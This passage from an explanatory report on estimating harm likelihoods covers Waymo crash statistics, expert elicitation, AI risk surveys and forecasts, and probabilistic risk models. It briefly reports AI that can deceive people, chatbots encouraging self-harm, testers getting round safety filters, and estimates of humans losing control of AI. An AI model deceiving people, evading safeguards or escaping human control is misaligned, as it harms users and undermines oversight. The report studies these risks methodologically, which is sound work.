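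Death rates are much harder to estimate than injury rates because deaths are rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used the same reasoning as the rule of three to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would need to cover about 275 million miles without a death. Injuries were about 70 times as common, so the same test for injuries would take about 4 million injury-free miles. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles if they were as safe as human drivers.

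Waymo's total is very close to 275 million miles, but that threshold assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise it to about 435 million. The human rate that Kalra and Paddock used also covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways. Waymo considers its mileage too small to draw a separate conclusion about fatal crashes. It does report a combined result for crashes that cause serious injury or death, with about 3 compared to the 58 expected at the human rate.

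Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving could not demonstrate safety before release, since a fleet of 100 cars would need 12.5 years of continuous driving to cover 275 million miles. Waymo has covered nearly that distance by running a commercial service in several cities. The public was therefore exposed to any risk from the cars while the company gathered evidence about it.

### Choosing the comparison group

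How much safer Waymo's cars appear than human drivers depends on which drivers they are compared with. In the parts of San Francisco where Waymo's cars do most of their driving, people have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and in the equivalent parts of Phoenix they have 1.95. Waymo's own rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% lower than the local human rate but only 66% lower than the Phoenix one. Waymo compares its cars with local drivers, which is fairer because both drive on the same streets.

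The comparison group also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That makes it the right group for judging whether a robotaxi makes present traffic safer, but not whether it drives better than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers is hard to calculate because nobody records how many miles they drive. The choice of comparison group sometimes makes little difference. Researchers found a 92% reduction in injury insurance claims for Waymo compared with drivers of all cars, and a 90% reduction compared with drivers of newer cars.

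For the booth's leak, the closest comparison group is other photo booth companies, but there may be so few that none has ever had a leak. Companies that store face images are more numerous but less similar, and companies that store any personal data are more numerous still. The best group depends partly on the cause of the leak. ClarityCheck's data was probably more attractive to thieves than photo booth pictures, so the company would be a poor comparison for a deliberate attack. But its database was open because someone had configured it wrongly, and a booth company could easily make the same mistake. An auditor could calculate one rate for attacks and another for such mistakes, choosing the comparison group for each before looking at the rates.

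### When the system has changed

A base rate describes the systems that produced the data. Waymo's 82% figure combines all the versions of its software that have driven without a human, with more weight on recent ones because they have driven more miles. A worse version released last month would barely affect the figure. Waymo could calculate a rate for each version, but each rate would be based on far fewer miles.

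Chatbots can change even faster. Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when American users sought support. They used results that OpenAI had published for its models, and put the share of bad responses at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The total for the year was about 4 million of 12 million conversations, or a third. An auditor who put "one third" in a chart in January 2026 would have overstated the latest rate by a factor of about four.

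The levels are less reliable than the trend. OpenAI's results came from conversations it had chosen for being "challenging", and Mengesha and colleagues applied those results to all conversations about self-harm on every company's chatbot. The true number of bad conversations may well be lower than 4 million, but it is almost certainly far higher than the 12 matching entries the researchers found in the AIID for that year.

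A chart should therefore give the dates and the version behind each rate, and note which changes would make the rate out of date. For example, the old miss rate no longer applies if the booth company retrains its smile detector, and the record of leaks no longer applies if the company moves its pictures to a new storage provider. Neither change affects the other record.

### When nothing has happened yet

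Suppose the booth company has kept all its pictures on one server for ten years without a leak. The formula for the base rate then gives zero, whatever the share reported. Few people would take this as proof that a leak is impossible, and statisticians have other ways to estimate the rate:

| Starting assumption | Calculation | Estimated chance of a leak per year |
|---|---|---|
| None (observed frequency) | 0 / 10 | 0% |
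| Jeffreys | 0.5 / 11 | 4.5% |
| Laplace | 1 / 12 | 8.3% |

Laplace's method starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. In effect, it adds two imaginary years to the record, one with a leak and one without. Jeffreys's method adds half a year of each, which amounts to assuming at the start that rates near 0 or 100% are more plausible than those in between. On the booth's bands, the first estimate is "low" and Laplace's and Jeffreys's are "mid", though all three use the same evidence. After 1,000 years without a leak, the first estimate would be 0%, Jeffreys's 0.05% and Laplace's 0.1%, and all three would fall in the same band.

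Neither Jeffreys's nor Laplace's assumption suits a leak very well. Hardly anyone would start out thinking a 90% yearly chance as plausible as a 1% chance. A base rate from similar companies is a more sensible starting point. If those companies had 3 leaks in 1,000 deployment-years (an invented figure), adding the booth's ten years without a leak gives 3 in 1,010, which only moves the estimate from 0.3% to 0.297%. The result depends almost entirely on whether the companies are similar.

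The company may also have had leaks that nobody noticed during its ten years without a known leak. If it would notice only one leak in ten, those years provide roughly as much evidence as one year in which it would notice every leak. It could learn more from the next ten years by recording every access to the picture server and having someone check the records.

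## How reliable are expert estimates of harms that have not yet happened?

When tests and past incidents aren't enough to estimate a likelihood, auditors usually ask people who know the field. The booth company did this informally when its security staff guessed 1 leak per 10,000 booths per year. Expert elicitation is a more careful, structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. It can't supply knowledge that none of the specialists has, but it can prevent some errors, such as a junior engineer deferring to the boss.

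### How to ask

If the company put five specialists in a room and asked for the chance of a leak, the first answer would influence the rest, and the most senior person would probably prevail. In the Delphi method, the experts answer separately and anonymously. An organiser then shows them the spread of answers and the reasons given, and they answer again, often for two or three rounds. Those who misread the question can correct themselves, and everyone can judge an argument without knowing who made it. But experts may also change their answers just to match the majority, so agreement in the last round doesn't prove the group is right.

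The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a group discussion between two rounds of private estimates. Each expert first studies the question and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, in that order. Starting with the extremes makes people think about how they could be wrong before they settle on a number. The group then discusses the differences between the estimates, mainly to find out whether everyone understood the question the same way. Each expert gives the second estimate privately so that nobody has to back down in public, and the organiser averages these estimates instead of pressing the group to agree.

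Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert's estimate equal weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed weighting experts by how well they answer calibration questions, whose answers the organiser can check but the experts can't look up. For the booth, one such question might be how many of last year's contractor accounts stayed open after the contractor had left. Each expert answers with a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value.

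Suppose that expert A's ranges contain 9 of 10 true answers and expert B's contain only 4 (all figures here are invented). If B's ranges were as reliable as B thinks, a result that bad would happen about once in 7,000 times, so Cooke's method gives B almost no weight. The score also rewards narrow ranges, because otherwise an expert could do well by making every range very wide. If A puts the yearly chance of a leak at 1 in 500 and B puts it at 1 in 10,000, a plain average gives about 1 in 950, while Cooke's weights give a figure close to A's.

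There is reasonable evidence that these procedures help when the questions have known answers. In a 1999 review of experiments, Rowe and Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of separate individuals' estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. But many of those experiments used students and general-knowledge questions. A fair test of Cooke's method uses some calibration questions to weight the experts and others to score the result. In such tests, his weights have mostly performed better than equal weights, but by a smaller margin than when the same questions are used for both purposes.

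Much of the benefit comes from asking more than one person. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which collected forecasts from 169 people. Some were specialists and others were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions, mostly about geopolitics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. That is roughly the difference between an average participant and one who is more accurate than five sixths of the others.

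Analysts also use elicitation to fill in causal models, asking a separate question about each step towards a harm. In both uses, the organiser has to assume that people who do well on questions with known answers will also do well on questions about the harm, and this assumption is weakest for harms that have never happened.

### What 272 experts believed

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest exercise of this kind on AI, a Delphi study that questioned 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons, but the experts gave probabilities only for those they said they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage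 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was within five years.

On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carry on as they are. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for dangerous capabilities, meaning AI that can, for example, deceive people, help design weapons or break into computers. AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks came next among the most severe risks, at 21.0%. When the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%. Four other risks also stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%.

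The 21.5% average has a 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval shows only how much the average might have changed with a different group of similar experts. Asking 10,000 such experts would have made it very narrow, even if they were all wrong in the same way.

An average can also differ greatly from what a typical expert thinks. If 30% of the experts had answered 60% and the other 70% had answered 5%, the average would also be 21.5%, more than four times what most of them answered. These answers are invented, but Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. A median beside each average would have shown whether a minority of high answers had raised it.

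Saeri and colleagues warn in a footnote that the figures summarise "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and nobody can check it here until 2030. But they also argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable", and cite dam safety guidelines. Those guidelines set limits for estimates that engineers can base on records of past failures and physical models of the dam, so applying such a limit to the panel's answers treats them as more than beliefs. MIT's public summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, also omits the distinction between belief and frequency in a headline, which states that the 18 risks "carry" a probability of at least 10%.

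The panel may also overrepresent people who worry about AI. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them took part, along with others who volunteered. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous has more reason to study its risks and to spend hours answering questions about them. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that domain experts often give higher probabilities to extreme events than superforecasters do.

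The ranking of the risks also depends on who answers. Overreliance on AI came 8th when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, but 20th in the severity ratings by people who claimed expertise in it. The two questions were different, so specialist knowledge may not be the only reason for the gap.

### One scale for deaths, money and privacy

The experts' five severity levels covered ten kinds of harm. Three of them show how hard it is to put everything on one scale:

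| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Worse injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Breach affecting up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, or worse |
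| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

A million deaths and a loss of $100 billion are both rated "catastrophic", which equates each death with a loss of $100,000. US agencies value each death at over $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, a million deaths would be more than a hundred times as bad as the financial loss. The "severe" level has the same problem, since it would include both ClarityCheck's 9 million exposed face images and a disaster that killed half a million people.

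If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any of those harms reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. This "any one" rule comes from the UN's human rights guidance, and it raises the overall estimates. If each of the ten kinds of harm independently had a 1% chance of reaching the catastrophic level, the chance that at least one would reach it would be 9.6%. An expert could therefore estimate a nearly 10% chance of catastrophe without thinking any particular catastrophe likely.

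The financial threshold for "catastrophic" was originally $10 billion. Six experts tested the questionnaire before the study, and some pointed out that this was too low. Some of the risks, such as cybercrime, already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year, so a catastrophe from them would have been close to certain. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the level below unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion now falls between the two levels.

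They acknowledge that small changes to these thresholds could move individual risks across the 10% line. Some risks could cross it even without a change to the scale, because their intervals include 10%. False or misleading information, for example, scored 12.8%, with an interval from 8.9% to 18.1%. The count of 18 is therefore uncertain, but the general finding that these experts are very worried doesn't depend on it.

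A reader also cannot combine the 18 figures, because the categories overlap. An AI that helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, would count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%, but only if the risks were independent. Saeri and colleagues say that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated and that they did not assess the joint probability.

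### Disagreeing about words and about the world

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower numbers. According to Saeri and colleagues, the tournaments' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35%, so the Delphi panel's 21.5% is about 60 to 2,000 times as high. But the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly. One definition required about 800 million deaths, so financial loss alone would not have counted.

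The different definitions could explain the whole gap if each tenfold increase in the death toll made an event between 4 and 14 times less likely. This could be true, since larger disasters are generally rarer. But nobody knows the right factor for AI, so the comparison can't show whether the two groups actually disagree about the risk.

Some confusion about wording remained in the Delphi panel after several rounds of feedback. One expert asked whether the harm from AI that works worse for some groups meant all the resulting harm or only the extra harm compared with a world without AI. The expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates kidney function in some patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get, the formula's extra harm might be small. Two experts who agreed on all the facts could therefore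 give very different answers if they interpreted the question differently.

The best evidence of a real disagreement about the world comes from an eight-week project in 2023, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The institute brought together 11 "sceptics", mostly superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" experts, and asked them how likely it was that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. At the start, the median sceptic said 0.10% and the median concerned expert said 25%, a 250-fold difference. By the end, after the sceptics had typically worked 80 hours each and the concerned experts 31, the medians were 0.12% and 20%.

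The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the 250-fold gap doesn't show how far experts usually differ. But a simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically valuable mental work. They disagreed about what would follow, including how soon AI would far surpass people in everything, whether it would develop dangerous goals, and how well society would respond.

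Timing explains a lot of the gap. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of terrible outcomes, such as a collapse in human wellbeing, the two groups' medians were 30% and 40%. The concerned experts expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. The groups seem to agree only over a very long period, and their views are still far apart for a government deciding what to do in the next decade.

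The sceptics and the concerned experts also compared AI with different kinds of past events, and an auditor choosing a base rate faces the same difficulty. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned experts reasoned from cases in which a more intelligent species, such as humans, had wiped out less intelligent ones. No count of past events can show which comparison is right for AI. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests that part of the gap between the groups may be a matter of wording after all, because people can use "probability" to mean how strong the evidence is or how plausible an outcome seems.

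An organiser can separate disagreement about what a question means from disagreement about the risk itself by rewriting the question and asking again. Suppose one of the booth's security staff puts the yearly chance of a leak at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100 (these figures are also invented). The second may be counting every time a contractor opens a picture without permission, while the first counts only pictures that appear online. If their estimates still differ after they agree on what counts as a leak, they disagree about how secure the booths are, and someone can look for evidence.

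### How past forecasts turned out

The tournament of 2022 has begun to provide some of that evidence, because 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Some of them concerned AI, including four about how well it would do on particular tests. Both groups thought the actual results of those four unlikely:

| What AI achieved | Probability given by domain experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
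|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four results may amount to only one surprise, since the same general improvement in language models lay behind all of them. On climate technology, the forecasters instead overestimated progress. The median superforecaster expected carbon-capture plants to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the domain experts expected 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

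Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. An auditor could also get an excellent score by predicting every year that the booths won't leak, but nobody could tell from that score whether the yearly risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

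More recent forecasts of AI progress have mostly been too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with events. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had done somewhat better, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, Todd writes, it had solved hundreds of important ones. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but by September it had reached 94%.

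Todd's sample of forecasts wasn't random and included some of his own. The record for 2025 alone is better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast was about right on two benchmarks, including FrontierMath, and fairly close on two others, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking skills.

### From progress to harm

Forecasters who underestimated AI's progress did not necessarily underestimate its dangers, because harm also depends on whether people use a capability, whether it works outside a test, and whether anyone stops them. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, even though they misjudged what it could do.

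Biology provides the closest comparison between forecasts of capability and forecasts of danger. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

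Most participants thought AI wouldn't reach that level until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. If the experts' estimates were consistent, the risk should then have been about 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed 77 other people later that year or soon after, their median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. Nobody necessarily contradicted themselves, since the two groups were different. Still, once AI gains a capability, auditors should be careful about relying on earlier estimates of what the risk would then be.

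That second survey also asked for a prediction that could soon be checked. Parry, Williams and colleagues describe it in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to carry out laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. A random half could use the internet and language models from mid-2025, some with their biological safeguards removed, and the others could use only the internet. Before the results came out, the forecasters predicted how many people in each group would complete all three core tasks:

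| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

About five people in the first group and four in the second succeeded. A trial this small could miss a modest benefit from the models, but probably not a success rate of 27%. The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. This is weak evidence that specialists make worse forecasts, because there were only 17 virologists and the differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant. It does suggest that virologists may forget how hard the work is for beginners.

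One group of forecasters expected AI to take years longer than it did to pass a written test of laboratory knowledge, which is a reason to raise estimates of harm. Another group expected AI to help beginners in the laboratory much more than it did, which is a reason to lower those estimates, although newer models may help beginners more than those of mid-2025 did. Too few forecasts of actual harm have been checked against outcomes to show which correction should be larger.

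Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions doesn't show whose long-term estimates are right either. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks by 2100. Learning the laboratory results had only a small effect on forecasters' estimates of the likelihood of an outbreak. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but only an outbreak, or many years without one, could show whether they had become more accurate.

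Even ten years without an epidemic would be weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the risk is 0.3% a year, the chance of ten years without an epidemic is 97%. If it is 1.5% a year, the chance is still 86%. That outcome is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under the lower estimate, though the higher estimate is five times as large.

The booth company can at least test its security staff's predictions of events that happen more often than leaks. Each month, it could ask them how many times the nightly deletion will fail and how many strangers will try to log in to the picture server. After a year, it would have enough answers to see who is regularly wrong, and it could give that person's estimate of leaks less weight. Accurate answers from the others would show that they understand the company's servers, but not that they can predict how thieves will use stolen pictures of faces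 in five years.

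## Does breaking a harm into steps give a better estimate?

The booth's security staff guessed the chance of a leak in one go. They could instead write down what has to happen before a stranger gets the pictures, estimate the chance of each step, and combine the estimates. Engineers call this probabilistic risk assessment. According to *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), the method became prominent in the Apollo space programme, and industries such as nuclear power and chemical manufacturing have since adopted it.

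Engineers usually draw the steps as a tree. An event tree starts from one event, such as a stolen password, and branches forward through what could follow. A fault tree starts from the harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the harm requires several events together, engineers multiply the probabilities. If any one of several events is enough, they calculate the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1.

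### The booth's leak in three steps

Suppose the company keeps all its pictures on one server, and the staff give a range for each step (all the booth's numbers are invented, as before):

| Step | Lowest | Highest | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone attacks the server within a year | 10% | 80% | 8 |
| The attack succeeds, if there is one | 1% | 30% | 30 |
| The thief gets usable pictures, if the attack succeeds | 50% | 100% | 2 |
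| All three happen | 0.05% | 24% | 480 |

The staff can multiply these numbers because each one assumes that the earlier steps have already happened. The resulting range covers all three of the booth's likelihood bands, so the company still doesn't know whether a leak is "low" or "high". But it now knows where most of the uncertainty comes from. It could hire security testers to try to break in, and if their work narrowed the second step to between 5% and 10%, the overall estimate would run from 0.25% to 8%, a 32-fold range. Learning exactly how often thieves attack such servers would still leave a 60-fold range.

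The two extremes are unlikely, since each requires all three estimates to be wrong in the same direction. Analysts often use a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from each range, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. If it treats each doubling within a range as equally likely, 90% of the results fall between 0.16% and 7.5%. The range shrinks from 480-fold to 47-fold without any new information about the server, because the simulation assumes that errors in the three estimates are unrelated. That assumption is doubtful if the same optimistic engineer supplied all three. The average also depends on how the values are picked, and is 2.1% with this method but 5.2% if every value in each range is equally likely.

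Smaller steps are not always easier to estimate. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) points out that an expert may know from experience how often attackers get into a certain kind of system without knowing every way they do it. Splitting the step forces the expert to list the ways, and the list will be incomplete. Different experts may also have different attacks in mind when they estimate the parts, so that the product of their estimates describes no attack that could really happen. Murray and colleagues stop splitting when there is data on a whole step but not on its parts.

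### Shared causes and missing paths

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives the wrong answer when people estimate each step separately and the steps have a common cause. Suppose two safeguards protect the pictures, a login check and an alarm that stops large downloads, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both safeguards fail together 1% of the time. But suppose one engineer maintains both, and both fail during the 5% of the year when she is away. If each still fails 10% of the time overall and their other failures are unrelated, they fail together 5.3% of the time.

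Analysts can represent such connections in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which events affect which others. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, recommends these networks partly because analysts can update them as test results and incidents come in. But they require many more estimates than assuming the events are independent. An event with five possible causes, each of which either happens or doesn't, can need 32 probabilities, one for each combination. The report notes that well-calibrated numbers are hard to get from experts, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) warns that there may not be enough data to fill in a complex network, so analysts may have to guess many of the probabilities.

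The booth's three steps also cover only leaks caused by an attack. Someone had left ClarityCheck's database open, so nobody had to break in. An employee could also copy the pictures. If an attack, an open database and an employee each independently had a 2% chance per year of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be 5.9%, almost three times the figure for an attack alone. Leaving out a path can only lower the total, although the total may still be too high if the other estimates are. Omissions are probably common, given how little the two hospital teams' lists of failures overlapped.

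The usual correction is to add a term, which statisticians call a "leak", for causes that nobody has listed. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the leak is important but set it to zero for simplicity.

### Estimating AI risks to the nearest power of ten

Risk modelling for the most advanced AI is still "nascent" compared with other safety-critical fields, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Wisakanto and colleagues propose a broad form of risk modelling for general-purpose AI. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its specialised knowledge, its access to the outside world, and the parts of society it could harm. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item were as strong as it plausibly could be and everything else stayed the same. They then trace the steps between the AI and the harm in both directions.

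A simple chain might multiply three probabilities: that the AI has a dangerous capability, that someone misuses this capability if it exists, and that the misuse causes harm. Test results can help estimate a step's probability. If testers got round a safety filter in 30% of attempts, assessors would treat the 30% as partial evidence and consider how closely the test resembled real misuse.

Assessors then put each scenario in one of nine likelihood bands, most of which span a factor of ten, and one of six severity levels. Wisakanto and colleagues chose wide bands to avoid false precision, but the booth's leak, at 0.05% to 24%, would still cover four of them. The bands also leave a gap between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. The severity scale starts at one death or $10 million of damage, so a typical booth leak would fall below the lowest level.

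For each scenario, assessors record their assumptions, the quality of the evidence, and how much the result would change if an important assumption were wrong. A reader who disagrees with the rating can then find the step they dispute, which they couldn't do with the booth's chart because it gives only the word "low".

The final report card shows the highest risk level found in each area and for the system as a whole. If assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons, they use the highest well-justified estimate. Wisakanto and colleagues want to avoid underestimating risks, but the highest of many uncertain estimates will usually be too high. If ten equally risky scenarios each have a one in four chance of being rated a band too high, there is a 94% chance that at least one will be. The report card can also understate the overall risk, because it doesn't add scenarios together. Ten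 separate scenarios with a 1% chance each would get the same risk level as one such scenario.

Wisakanto and colleagues report that risk experts who reviewed their framework liked its structure, but they don't compare any of its estimates with what later happened. They concede that different assessors may not get the same results, and that the results depend on the assessors' competence, honesty and independence. They argue that a rough answer covering many dangers is still more useful than a precise answer about a few.

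### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the nonprofit SaferAI, chose depth over breadth. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a type of target and a kind of attack.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
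3. Estimate these four quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that measure relevant AI skills.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation, which produces a range of possible yearly damage.

Multiplying the four quantities gives the expected damage per year. If 100 attackers make 20 attempts each, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $200,000 (invented figures), the damage is $20 million a year. If AI raised each of the four quantities by half, the total would rise about fivefold, to $101 million. A company that looked only at whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss most of that increase.

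A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited agreed to take part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They followed the IDEA protocol, with its two rounds of private estimates. Estimating all ten quantities at all five levels of AI ability would have required 50 estimates from each expert in each round, each with a range and reasons.

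For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage, and AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks raised it further. None of the four quantities was the main cause across all scenarios, so AI seemed to help with both the number of attacks and their quality. The expected damage fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This may be partly because the simulated experts thought AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates without AI, which lowered the averages even where they expected little change. Some of the apparent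 fall therefore came from how the language model answered the questions.

Only the ransomware scenario allows a comparison with human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If three estimates are each half as high, their product is one eighth as high. In some cases, the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases total damage was more than ten times the simulated experts'.

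The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help to compare risks and set priorities. Even those uses may be unreliable. Comparing two figures from the same model can cancel out errors that affect both, but the tenfold gap between people's estimates and the language model's appeared in just such a comparison, between damage with AI and damage without it. If the size of the gap varies between scenarios, it could also change how they rank.

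The human experts were not a reliable standard either. One gave an estimate that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, apparently without noticing that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. To test one expert who reviewed the original estimates, Murray and colleagues secretly replaced three of the twelve probabilities with false ones. The expert objected to all three, which suggests that a reviewer can catch large errors, but not that the other nine probabilities were right.

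In the models, defenders also don't improve their security in response, and attackers can always get round an AI's safeguards, so the models may overestimate the damage. Other simplifications would lead to underestimates. The experts' ranges for average damage may not allow enough for rare, enormous losses, and the models leave out the likelihood that more attackers will try if attacks become more successful. Nobody has records that connect a benchmark score with the success of real attacks, so the link between the two is entirely a matter of judgement.

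### The chance that the model is wrong

A simulation can make such judgements look much more certain than they are. A preprint posted in June 2026 used a fault tree to estimate a 12.8% chance that humans will lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. That interval is far narrower than the range of expert opinion, and the preprint presents the narrowness as a sign that the result is robust.

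The model has six threats and 17 entries for safeguards against them, each with a range of probabilities. The preprint states that many of these ranges were inferred and that no source gives the figures directly. Setting every input to the lower-risk end of its range gives about 4%, and setting every input to the higher-risk end gives about 30%. The published interval is much narrower because the simulation picks each input independently, so high values mostly cancel low ones. One safeguard, techniques for keeping advanced AI aligned with human intentions, appears under three threats. The simulation picks a separate failure rate for it each time, although weakness against one threat could be evidence of weakness against the others.

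When the preprint's own sensitivity test moves the starting probabilities of all six threats together, the estimate ranges from 8.2% to 17.9%, which extends well outside the 90% interval. Even that wider range depends on the list of threats being complete and on the preprint combining them correctly.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg have proposed a way to allow for mistakes in the argument itself. Let X be the harm, and let A mean that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then:

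P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) is the chance of the harm if the argument is sound, which is the only number that the model provides. Suppose it is one in a million. Suppose also that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and that the chance of harm would then be 1%. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million, eleven times the model's figure. Ten of the 11 come from the possibility of a mistake. A more detailed model that lowered its own figure to one in a billion would barely help, because the total would still be about 10 in a million. To lower it further, the analysts would have to make a mistake less likely, for instance by asking a separate team to estimate the risk in a different way.

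But P(X|not A) is also a guess. If the chance of harm after a mistake were 0.01% instead of 1%, the total would be only 1.1 in a million. The analysts may also have been too pessimistic, in which case correcting their error would lower the estimate, but when a model gives a very small number, there is much more room for the true risk to be higher than lower. *Characterizing the Probability Law on Time Until Core Damage With PRA* (2020) similarly concludes that probabilistic assessments of nuclear reactors generally underestimate the risk when their assumptions don't hold.

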